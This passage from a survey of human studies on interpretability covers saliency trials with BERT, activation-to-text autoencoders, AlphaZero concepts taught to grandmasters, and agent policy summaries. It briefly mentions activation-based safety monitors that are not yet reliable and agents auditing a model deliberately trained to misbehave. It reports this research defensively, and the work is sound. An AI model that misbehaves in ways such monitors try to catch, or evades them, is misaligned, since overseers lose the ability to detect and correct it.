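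Deception is a good subject for such a trial because people judge it correctly only about 60% of the time, while the models were right almost 90% of the time. Participants therefore couldn't predict a model well by judging the review themselves and assuming that the model agreed. During training, they saw the model's response to every edit, and most groups also saw highlighted words. A test review without highlighting followed every two training reviews, so participants had less time to forget what they had learned than in Hase and Bansal's trial.

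The main model was BERT, a neural network for language. Some participants saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights from a surrogate, a simple word-counting model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 other reviews. The surrogate gives each word one fixed weight. Another group saw the surrogate's highlights and a list of the 20 words that most strongly suggested each answer.

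| Explanation in training | Correct guesses of BERT's answer | Test reviews flipped | Fall in BERT's confidence at test (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Surrogate's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's, because participants could try as many edits as they had time for and saw the model's answers to an average of about 225 versions of the reviews.

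The methods did differ on the editing task. People who had seen the word lists flipped more than twice as many test reviews as people who had seen no explanation, a clearly significant difference. The surrogate's highlights may have helped without the lists, but the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.1). Integrated gradients helped only while people could see the highlights, and LIME didn't help at all.

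LIME's failure was probably related to its fidelity. The first word people replaced in a review was one of LIME's most highlighted words 67% of the time, a higher rate than with any other method. So people were following the explanation, but their edits to those words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits guided by integrated gradients or the surrogate.

Although the surrogate only approximated BERT, agreeing with it on 88% of the extra reviews, it helped participants because it gave each word the same weight in every review. They could learn once that a word suggests a fake and use that again, while LIME and integrated gradients gave the same word a new score in each review. Knowing a few such words is enough to push a review towards the other answer, but predicting the answer requires people to weigh all the words in the review together.

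Another part of the trial used a simple model that adds up word weights, so the highlights were a complete and exact explanation of its answers. People who saw them guessed the model's answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. The highlights helped people change the model's answer on many more reviews during training, but not in the test. People who had seen highlights also reduced the model's confidence by three points more in the test. The paper's text describes this difference as significant, but the interval in its table just includes zero.

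Baer and colleagues' 2026 trial with curves and overlays helps to separate bad explanations from explanations that people can't use. Accurate overlays worked better than inaccurate ones but did not guarantee understanding. Even with perfect overlays and an artificial task with a single pattern to find, fewer than half of the participants predicted the AI well. This adds to the findings of 2020 and 2021 more than it overturns them.

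### Translating internal activity into text

A feature attribution refers to parts of the input, even when a language model puts it into words. A newer approach tries to describe what a network computes between its input and output. At each word or piece of a word, a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the rest of the network uses to choose what to write. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate activations into ordinary text.

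The difficulty is that nobody has a correct translation to compare with. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work, describes the solution as working backwards. One copy of the language model turns an activation a into a text t, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for making the recovered version â as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as:

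1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here ā is the average activation. A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means the activation could be recovered perfectly from the text. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure of fidelity shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the information lies in what the words mean to a human reader. The researchers point out that nothing in the objective requires readable text. To make it readable, they first trained the system on another language model's summaries of passages, then discouraged it from drifting too far from that style. The translations still contain false statements. For example, when a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the translation may name a king who does not appear in the passage. The general theme is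 usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of neighbouring words.

In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The translation at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The researchers edited the translation to be about a mouse and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence than a plausible translation alone, because it shows that the translated content affected what the model wrote. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were garbled.

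The researchers also tested whether the translations help AI agents audit a model trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the translations found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents without them. The test didn't measure how much human readers would learn. To measure that in a trial like Hase and Bansal's, researchers would have to show people translations of some activations and then ask them to predict what the model does in new cases.

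Returning examples instead of descriptions can reduce the risk of invented details. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write texts that strongly produce a given pattern of activity in another model. Anyone can check whether a text produces the pattern by running the second model on it. But readers have to work out what the examples have in common, just as they have to interpret a saliency map for themselves.

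Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to try to explain networks fully by breaking them down into understandable components. That has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Translating activations into text has proved more manageable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

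Such a tool can help investigators even if it doesn't let anyone predict the model's behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's output suggested that the model had inferred the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search its training data, where they found questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

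## Can people learn a skill from what is found inside a neural network?

The trials with reviews and photographs tested how well people could predict a network's outputs. When a network is better at a task than any person, people may also want to learn the task from it, as students learned from Metagol's rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether people can learn this way from a neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

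*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that researchers can recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero was never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but human players don't.

### Finding an idea before anyone can name it

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to explore a tree of moves and replies. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. For each position along a line, the network produces an activation, which is a list of 16,384 numbers in the layers the researchers examined.

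These were late layers. In a different chess network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the later ones. This suggests that late layers are a sensible place to look for unfamiliar ideas.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in the activation z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, they solve this problem:

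minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation after t moves of a rejected one. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the numbers.

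Take an invented network whose activations have three numbers:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one move | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |
| After two moves | (4, 0, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (3, −3, 0) |

A list of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so this example requires the preferred line to score at least 1 more at each step. The best solution is then v = (0.5, 0, 0), which puts the preferred line ahead by 1 and then by 1.5. The concept is whatever the first number stands for, and the researchers don't need to know what that is.

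To reduce noise, they compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They then looked for other positions where the same v satisfies the same kind of inequalities. They called these positions prototypes and used them as chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

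### Choosing what to teach

Many of the vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they represent something that players already know or that applies to only one position. The researchers began with difficult positions, in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. They then filtered the concepts twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the teacher on some prototypes and tested it on the others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student improved faster on the test prototypes when it trained on prototypes than when it trained on random positions. This filter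 removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did, so some of the benefit wasn't specific to the concept. The prototypes may have been more instructive positions.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from the activations. They did the same with AlphaZero's own games, then tried to rebuild each concept vector by combining patterns from one set or the other:

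novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

The error is the squared distance between v and the closest vector the patterns can produce. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns the researchers tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so only 17 or 18 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A positive score means a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't prove that no player has ever had the idea.

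### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player attempted a similar number of new puzzles on the same concepts.

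The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, but by only five, three, two and one puzzles. (The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.) If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, the chance of all four improving would have been 1 in 16.

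Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A test that counts only the rises and falls gives p = 0.11. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, however the gains were distributed, so the average gain is less than three times its standard error. This is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

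### What did the players learn?

The players never saw a rule or a label for a concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas without Black's pawn move White would be losing.

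Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards. Yet Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the two examples have in common. They wrote the descriptions themselves after finding the concept in the network, and warn that these may not capture it fully.

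The players may therefore have learned something more general than a particular concept. After a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move was often wrong, a player might start looking for strange moves and solve more puzzles that way. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway, so the training is less likely to have primed them to do so. That is reasonable, but the study had no comparison group to test it.

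The study had no self-learning group, so it doesn't measure an explanatory effect in Ai and colleagues' sense. It is also unclear what self-learning would mean here, because the players were already studying examples with answers. The network analysis was used to choose the examples, and the search produced the continuations. To measure the effect of this choice, researchers would need a second group of players to study equally hard positions taken at random from AlphaZero's games, with the same kind of continuations. Schut and colleagues used a similar control for the student networks, but not for people.

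Another test could help show whether people have learned a machine concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking them to predict the concept's value in new cases. A grandmaster, for example, might see a new position and say whether the concept applies. A general habit of looking for strange moves would be little help with this.

### Trials with a comparison group

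Later trials with images did include people who learned from ordinary examples. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, taught students to distinguish monarch butterflies from viceroys, and two types of simulated black hole. Their method also uses a direction inside a network. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract the average list for one class from the average for the other:

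Δ = average for viceroys − average for monarchs

The researchers add a multiple of Δ to the list for one monarch, and an image generator uses the result to draw that butterfly as a viceroy. Learners watch one picture turn into the other, with no description of the changes.

Three groups of ten students studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group saw only labelled examples. The other two groups spent one minute on those examples and two minutes on transitions, which this method made for one group and an older method made for the other.

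| Study material | Butterflies correct | Black holes correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled examples only | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| Examples and transitions, older method | 62.8% | 77.2% |
| Examples and transitions, new method | 87.8% | 90.8% |

The new transitions had an explanatory effect of 0.26 for butterflies (p = 0.004) and 0.12 for black holes (p = 0.016). The older ones made almost no difference, so seeing one class turn into another isn't enough by itself. The edits have to bring out features that people can use, and they can also bring out the wrong ones. For two species of grass that grow in different climates, the method changed the background more than the plant, and a learner might have concluded that the background distinguished the species.

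Earlier trials highlighted parts of real images instead of generating new ones. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), people who saw which regions distinguished two kinds of bird later identified 78.8% of test birds correctly, compared with 71.1% for people without explanations.

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a network to choose and alter the images people practised on. They found that the network's score for the correct class predicts how easily people recognise an image. Learners began with easy images, which the researchers altered slightly to raise the score further, and gradually moved on to harder, unaltered ones. A randomly assigned control group practised on the same number of ordinary images, and everyone saw the right answer after each one.

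On new, unaltered images, accuracy rose from 47% to 60% for four species of moth and from 38% to 47% for four kinds of skin lesion, compared with 25% for guessing. But people who saw easier, unaltered images in random order reached 58% and 45%, which was not significantly different from the results of the full method. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing suitable examples. This makes it more plausible that AlphaZero's puzzles helped the grandmasters, but it also shows that well-chosen examples can help for reasons largely unrelated to a particular concept.

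### When are examples enough?

People had already defined the categories in these image trials. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn a strategy that they almost never find themselves. Players made ten moves around a network of points, and each move added to or reduced their score. Moves worth 400 points became available only after at least three moves that lost 50 each. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, while the better strategy could earn up to 2,650. A program found the better strategy after about five minutes of reinforcement learning.

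The researchers placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first-generation players were programs. Later players chose a demonstrator from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks alone. They saw no written advice.

None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy, and it appeared in only one of the 15 all-human populations. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation learned it, although only the second generation could learn directly from the programs. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations described the strategy in writing. So some people can work out a rule from examples and put it into words.

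The all-human populations are a good control for the programs' discovery, because people in them also watched and copied others. But the trial didn't compare watching with reading a rule, and the researchers didn't extract anything from inside the network. Learners saw only its moves. The strategy, accepting small losses early to reach larger gains, is also simple enough to state in a sentence. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long and exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on.

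In Muggleton and colleagues' chemistry experiment, by contrast, examples were not enough, and students did much better once they could read the rule. This may be because the examples revealed less. A list of exothermic pairs doesn't show which intermediate substance connects each pair, while a demonstration in Brinkmann and colleagues' task shows the surprising step and its reward. AlphaZero's continuations are more like the demonstrations, since they show what a strange move leads to.

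If the grandmasters improved because of the concepts, they learned those concepts without being given a rule. Their improvement would then meet the part of Michie's ultra-strong criterion about human performance. A trial could compare teaching a concept through puzzles with teaching it through a written rule, but someone would first have to work out AlphaZero's rule.

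## How does a policy summary choose what to show, and what do viewers learn?

A policy summary consists of examples chosen to teach people about an agent, whereas the AlphaZero researchers chose their puzzles to improve people's chess. An agent may pass through thousands of states in a few games, but most people will watch only a few minutes of play, so what they learn depends heavily on which minutes they see.

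### Finding the moments that matter

HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's algorithm, uses numbers that many agents already compute. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The algorithm builds a film as the agent plays:

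1. It computes the importance of each state the agent reaches.
2. It adds the state to the film if there is room. If the film is full, the new state replaces the least important one, provided that it is more important.
3. It saves the play around the chosen state as a clip.
4. It then skips a fixed number of states, so that clips don't overlap.

In Amir and Amir's trials, the agent played 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, and the summary video had five 40-state clips. Ten states in each clip came after the important state, and the rest led up to it.

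In this game, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. Suppose a film has room for two clips and the agent reaches these three states, well apart and in this order (the numbers are invented):

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power pellet nearby, no ghosts | 450 | 300 | 150 |
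| Ghost approaching in the top corridor | 320 | 40 | 280 |
| Ghost approaching in the bottom corridor | 350 | 50 | 300 |

HIGHLIGHTS adds the first two states because the summary has room for them. The third state is more important than the one with the power pellet, so HIGHLIGHTS replaces the power pellet state with it. The summary therefore shows two similar escapes.

A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this repetition by comparing each new state only with the most similar state in the film. The escape in the bottom corridor then replaces the one in the top corridor. The film shows one escape and one power pellet, so viewers learn more about how the agent plays.

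Because the scores come from the agent, a summary can miss a bad agent's faults. An agent that had not learned that ghosts are dangerous might value running away at 320 and running into the ghost at 310. The importance would be only 10, so the summary would leave out the mistake that viewers most need to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem and suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

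The gap between the best and worst actions is also uninformative when an agent has many possible actions, because one of them is nearly always terrible. For example, a car could swerve off the road at any moment. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) use a later version of the measure, the gap between the best action and the second best. If three actions have values of 100, 98 and 0, the original measure gives 100 and the later one gives 2.

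### Can viewers tell which agent is better?

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited on Mechanical Turk watched films of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a ten-cent bonus each time they chose the better agent.

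Every participant judged all three pairs of agents using three kinds of video: HIGHLIGHTS summaries, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of play. The clips from the start show what someone would see if they watched an agent until they ran out of time.

The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, this would raise the figure to 78%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001, but its test statistic implies about 0.008. When each pair of agents was considered separately, the difference was significant only for the middle pair (400 and 2,000 games). The researchers suggest that the two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any film, and the weakest and strongest were easy to distinguish even with random clips.

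HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 12 compared with the opening clips, largely because the opening clips were misleading. If people chose correctly less than about 92% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, an odds ratio of 12 means they chose correctly less than half the time with the opening clips. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and many viewers concluded that it would soon be caught. Random clips are therefore the fairer comparison.

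In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat random clips by factors of 3.1 and 5.2 respectively. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training. Its film of the weaker agent included a clip in which a ghost caught the agent, and many viewers mentioned this when they explained their choice.

Different people could see different random clips, but each agent apparently had only one HIGHLIGHTS film. The results therefore depend on a handful of films, no matter how many people watched them, and other clips from the same agents might have worked better or worse.

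Viewers also had little idea how much they had learned from a film. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a short film has left out, so they may think they have seen enough.

### Choosing examples that let viewers work out the rest

Another way to choose examples is to pick those that would let viewers predict what the agent does in all other situations. The right examples depend on how viewers generalise from what they see.

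Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compare two possibilities. Viewers may work out what the agent wants and then predict how it would go about getting it. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Or viewers may find a similar situation in the summary and assume that the agent will do the same again, which is imitation learning. In either case, the task is to find the set T of k examples that maximises:

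ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

- π* is the agent's real policy.
- M is the assumed way of generalising.
- π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer who generalises in this way would reconstruct from T.
- ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

The two assumptions call for different examples. Suppose an agent moves over coloured tiles and gets a different reward for each colour. At a fork with blue on the left and green on the right, it goes left. Viewers who think about goals learn that it prefers blue to green and can predict what it will do whenever it must choose between those colours. Another fork with blue and green would teach them nothing new, so the next example should involve a different pair of colours. Viewers who predict by copying similar cases learn only what the agent does when blue is on the left and green is on the right. They need examples spread over the situations the agent is likely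 to meet.

Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on 147 people recruited online. One task used coloured tiles like these. The other used a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent read six blood measurements and decided which of two drugs to give, if any. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. Each person saw one summary, which stayed on the screen, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares people's results with those of two programs, one that inferred goals and one that copied similar cases.

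| Task | Summary designed for | Program that infers goals | Program that copies | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV treatment | Inferring goals | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| HIV treatment | Copying | 33% | 67% | 45% |
| Coloured tiles | Inferring goals | 100% | 11% | 37% |
| Coloured tiles | Copying | 22% | 78% | 38% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. People answered about one more question in nine correctly with the summary designed for copying (p < 0.001). They therefore did worse when the summary didn't match their method, as the programs did.

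But the researchers had picked summaries and test states where the programs showed a clear contrast. Across all the HIV states outside the summary, the copying program scored 89% with the summary designed for it and 76% with the other one. On ordinary states, the wrong summary would probably lower people's scores less than the trial suggests.

With the coloured tiles, the choice of summary made no difference. About 27% of people described inferring goals and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The first group was right 66% of the time and the second 27%. People who understood the task better may also have been more likely to describe a goal, so thinking about goals may not have caused the higher scores. Even the people who described inferring goals did no better with the summary designed for them.

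No group made predictions without a summary, so the trial doesn't measure how much the summaries helped. The only benchmark is random guessing, which would have scored 25% on the HIV task and 20% on the tile task. People did better than that with every summary, but got more than half the answers wrong.

People also interpreted the examples differently from the programs that simulated viewers. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts instead of the individual measurements. A summary that is ideal for a simulated viewer may therefore be far from ideal for a real one.

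### Starting from what the viewer already believes

People rarely come to an agent with no expectations, and an example that confirms what they already think teaches them little. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein make this the basis for choosing examples in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, workshop proceedings that Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited. Their method represents the viewer's beliefs as a range of possible rewards that the agent might be pursuing. It scores each action a in state s by:

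P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, R) over the rewards R that the viewer considers possible

Suppose the agent would take an action with probability 0.9 under its true reward. The viewer considers four rewards equally likely, and the action's probabilities under them are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the action scores 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. If the probability were 0.9 under all four rewards, the action would score only 1. The method therefore favours actions that surprise the viewer but make sense once the viewer knows the true reward. It also plans ahead, because each example changes what the viewer will find surprising next.

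This choice of examples brought the simulated viewer's beliefs closer to the true reward. The researchers haven't yet tested it on people, whose beliefs are harder to find out.

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, had already tried to estimate real people's beliefs with quizzes. Their program has a list of policies the agent might be following. It asks the viewer what the agent will do in a few states, works out which policies fit the answers, and then chooses examples to raise the viewer's belief in the true one. It also accounts for the chance that the viewer will misunderstand an example. Suppose a viewer gives the true policy a 20% chance and would raise this to 50% after understanding an example. If the program estimates a 50% chance that the viewer will understand it, the predicted belief is 35%.

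The researchers tested the program on 30 students, 15 of whom got personalised examples. All of them first learned how a simulated robot behaved. They then heard that a software update might have changed its behaviour, and saw six more examples. In one task they had to work out which doors the robot went to, and in the other the order in which it carried out rescue jobs. On questions about the robot's priorities in the first task, students with personalised examples scored 86% and the others scored 71%. In the rescue task, the scores were 88% and 77%. The researchers call the improvement significant but give no p-values, and with so few students the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

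It is also unclear how well the quizzes measured beliefs. In an earlier test, the researchers told 33 people online what the robot would do and checked whether the program could identify the policy from their answers. In the rescue task, it identified the policy for 12 people and picked one that behaved almost identically for another seven. In the other task, it identified the policy for two people and picked a near-identical one for another 12. But many participants' answers didn't match what they had been told, so the program may have been right about some of their beliefs even when it picked a different policy.

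Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne had described summarising as a collaboration between agents and people. The quizzes make it more collaborative, since the viewer's answers help determine what comes next. Taking quizzes may also help people directly by making them think, but both groups took them, so this can't explain the difference between the groups.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries may be a poor way to compare two agents. If both agents are good, they will often rate the same moments as important and act the same way in them. The two summaries will then look alike, even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

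Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks directly for differences between two agents. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm also checks which action the other agent would have taken. When the actions differ, the algorithm lets the second agent play on from that point for a few steps, then returns to the leader's game. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations they encounter.

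Many disagreements are trivial. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, they may end up in much the same place. The algorithm therefore scores a disagreement by comparing where the two agents end up. It scales both agents' values to between 0 and 1, adds the two values for each final state, and takes the difference between the totals. Suppose the agents value one car's final position at 0.8 and 0.7, and the other's at 0.8 and 0.65. The totals are 1.5 and 1.45, so the disagreement scores only 0.05. Now suppose one frog reaches a safe log that the agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, while the other faces a passing car in a position they value at 0.2 and 0.1. This disagreement scores 1.4 and is likely to be included in the film.

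The frogs come from Frogger, a game where the player crosses a busy road and then a river. The first trial used three agents that all played reasonably well. An expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at seeing oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and an agent with half as much training averaged 50,000. Each of 74 people saw either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS films and picked the better player in each pair of agents. For all three pairs, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS films chose correctly significantly more often.

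The HIGHLIGHTS viewers had trouble partly because of a single clip, which showed the expert agent jumping back and forth between logs. Several people wrongly decided that the agent was indecisive, although it scored twice as many points as its rivals.

The two kinds of film also differed in format. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents together on screen, starting from the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS used a separate film for each agent. Viewers might have done almost as well if they had seen both agents together in moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The trial supports showing agents side by side at points of disagreement, but it doesn't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the moments chosen.

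In a second trial, 45 people watched agents drive on a motorway and judged which one gave more weight to, for example, speed or keeping its distance. Everyone saw both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS films. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mainly because the clips chosen for the HIGHLIGHTS film of an agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, so it looked like an agent trained to prefer that lane.

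DISAGREEMENTS had a similar problem in the other comparison. Its clips showed one agent in an empty lane, where it could drive fast, which made the agent seem less careful about distance than it was. Most people found the two methods equally useful.

### Summarising a team

Films are harder to follow when several agents work at once, since important events may happen in different places and their order may vary. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a diagram of the jobs instead. It shows who did each job and which jobs had to come first. Suppose robot 1 clears some debris and then helps to lift a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the beam:

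```
clear debris (robot 1) ---+
                          +---> lift beam (robots 1 and 2)
put out fire (robot 2) ---+
```

Both earlier jobs come before the beam, but the diagram doesn't show which of the two came first, because neither robot's record includes that information. The algorithm builds the diagram by going through each robot's list of completed jobs, adding any new job, and drawing an arrow to it from the job before. If two robots share a job, it appears once with both names. Finally, it removes arrows that add no information. The researchers prove that the diagram never contradicts or omits any part of a robot's record.

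This guarantee covers only one run, and the next may be different. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven jobs, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. A user who saw only one diagram would not know what the team usually does. For the trial, the researchers showed the three most common plans and how often each had occurred.

Twenty people answered six questions with this summary and six with a flowchart for each robot. The questions were about which robots could do a job, which were most likely to do it, and whether one job always had to come before another. People averaged 4.25 correct answers with the summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01).

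Participants saw the new summary as a table of jobs and a list of ordering rules rather than as a diagram. The list nearly gives the answer to a question about order, while anyone using the flowcharts has to combine several of them. The trial shows that people can find facts about the team more easily with the new summary, but it doesn't show that they can better predict what the team would do in a new situation.

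In a separate study, 21 people received not a summary but answers to particular questions, such as when the robots would do a job or why they hadn't done it. The answers distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may matter. In the example above, an answer about the debris would say that the fire may have to be out first, since the order is unknown. People made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with a simpler version that left out the "may" conditions. The effects were very large, but the simpler version lacked some of the information people needed.

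### What a film leaves out

A clip shows what an agent did, but viewers have to guess why. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man turns left when a ghost is on her right and a power pellet is on her left. She may be running away, going for the pellet, or both. The clip fits all three explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do once the pellet is gone. Researchers have tried to supply these reasons by adding saliency maps, breaking down the reward that the agent expects, or having a language model describe the behaviour.

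Viewers can also mistake a rare event for a habit. Five clips of 40 states cover only a tiny part of 50 games. If a ghost catches one agent in a single game and another agent in 25 games, each summary might contain one such clip, and viewers couldn't tell which agent gets caught more often. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommend that summaries show how likely each situation is.

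People chose the better agent more often when they saw important moments than when they saw clips chosen at random. When Amir and Amir combined the data from their two experiments, HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips for all three pairs of agents. Amitai and Amir cite a later study by Huber and colleagues that also found an advantage over random selection. Good and bad agents may look much the same while eating dots in an empty corridor. Random clips are also representative only on average, so a set of five can be unrepresentative by chance.

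This argument for selecting important moments is good when people need to judge an agent's ability, but weaker when they need to know how often something happens, such as how many times an hour a self-driving car brakes sharply. A video of the car's most important moments would probably make sharp braking look far more common than it is.

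## Can a network or an agent be restated as rules people can read?

A set of rules can cover every situation an agent might face, while a film shows only a few. MIPlain learned its rules by playing, but researchers can also start from a neural network that already plays well and fit a simpler surrogate to its decisions, a process called distillation. The surrogate has to represent the agent's whole policy, unlike an anchor, which is a rule for a single prediction. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for turning what a trained model has learned into symbols that both people and computers can interpret.

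People can replace the network with a surrogate, in which case the rules they read are the policy that makes the decisions. They can also keep the network and read the surrogate to learn about it, but then they also depend on how closely the surrogate's rules match the network's behaviour.

### Learning a tree from a network

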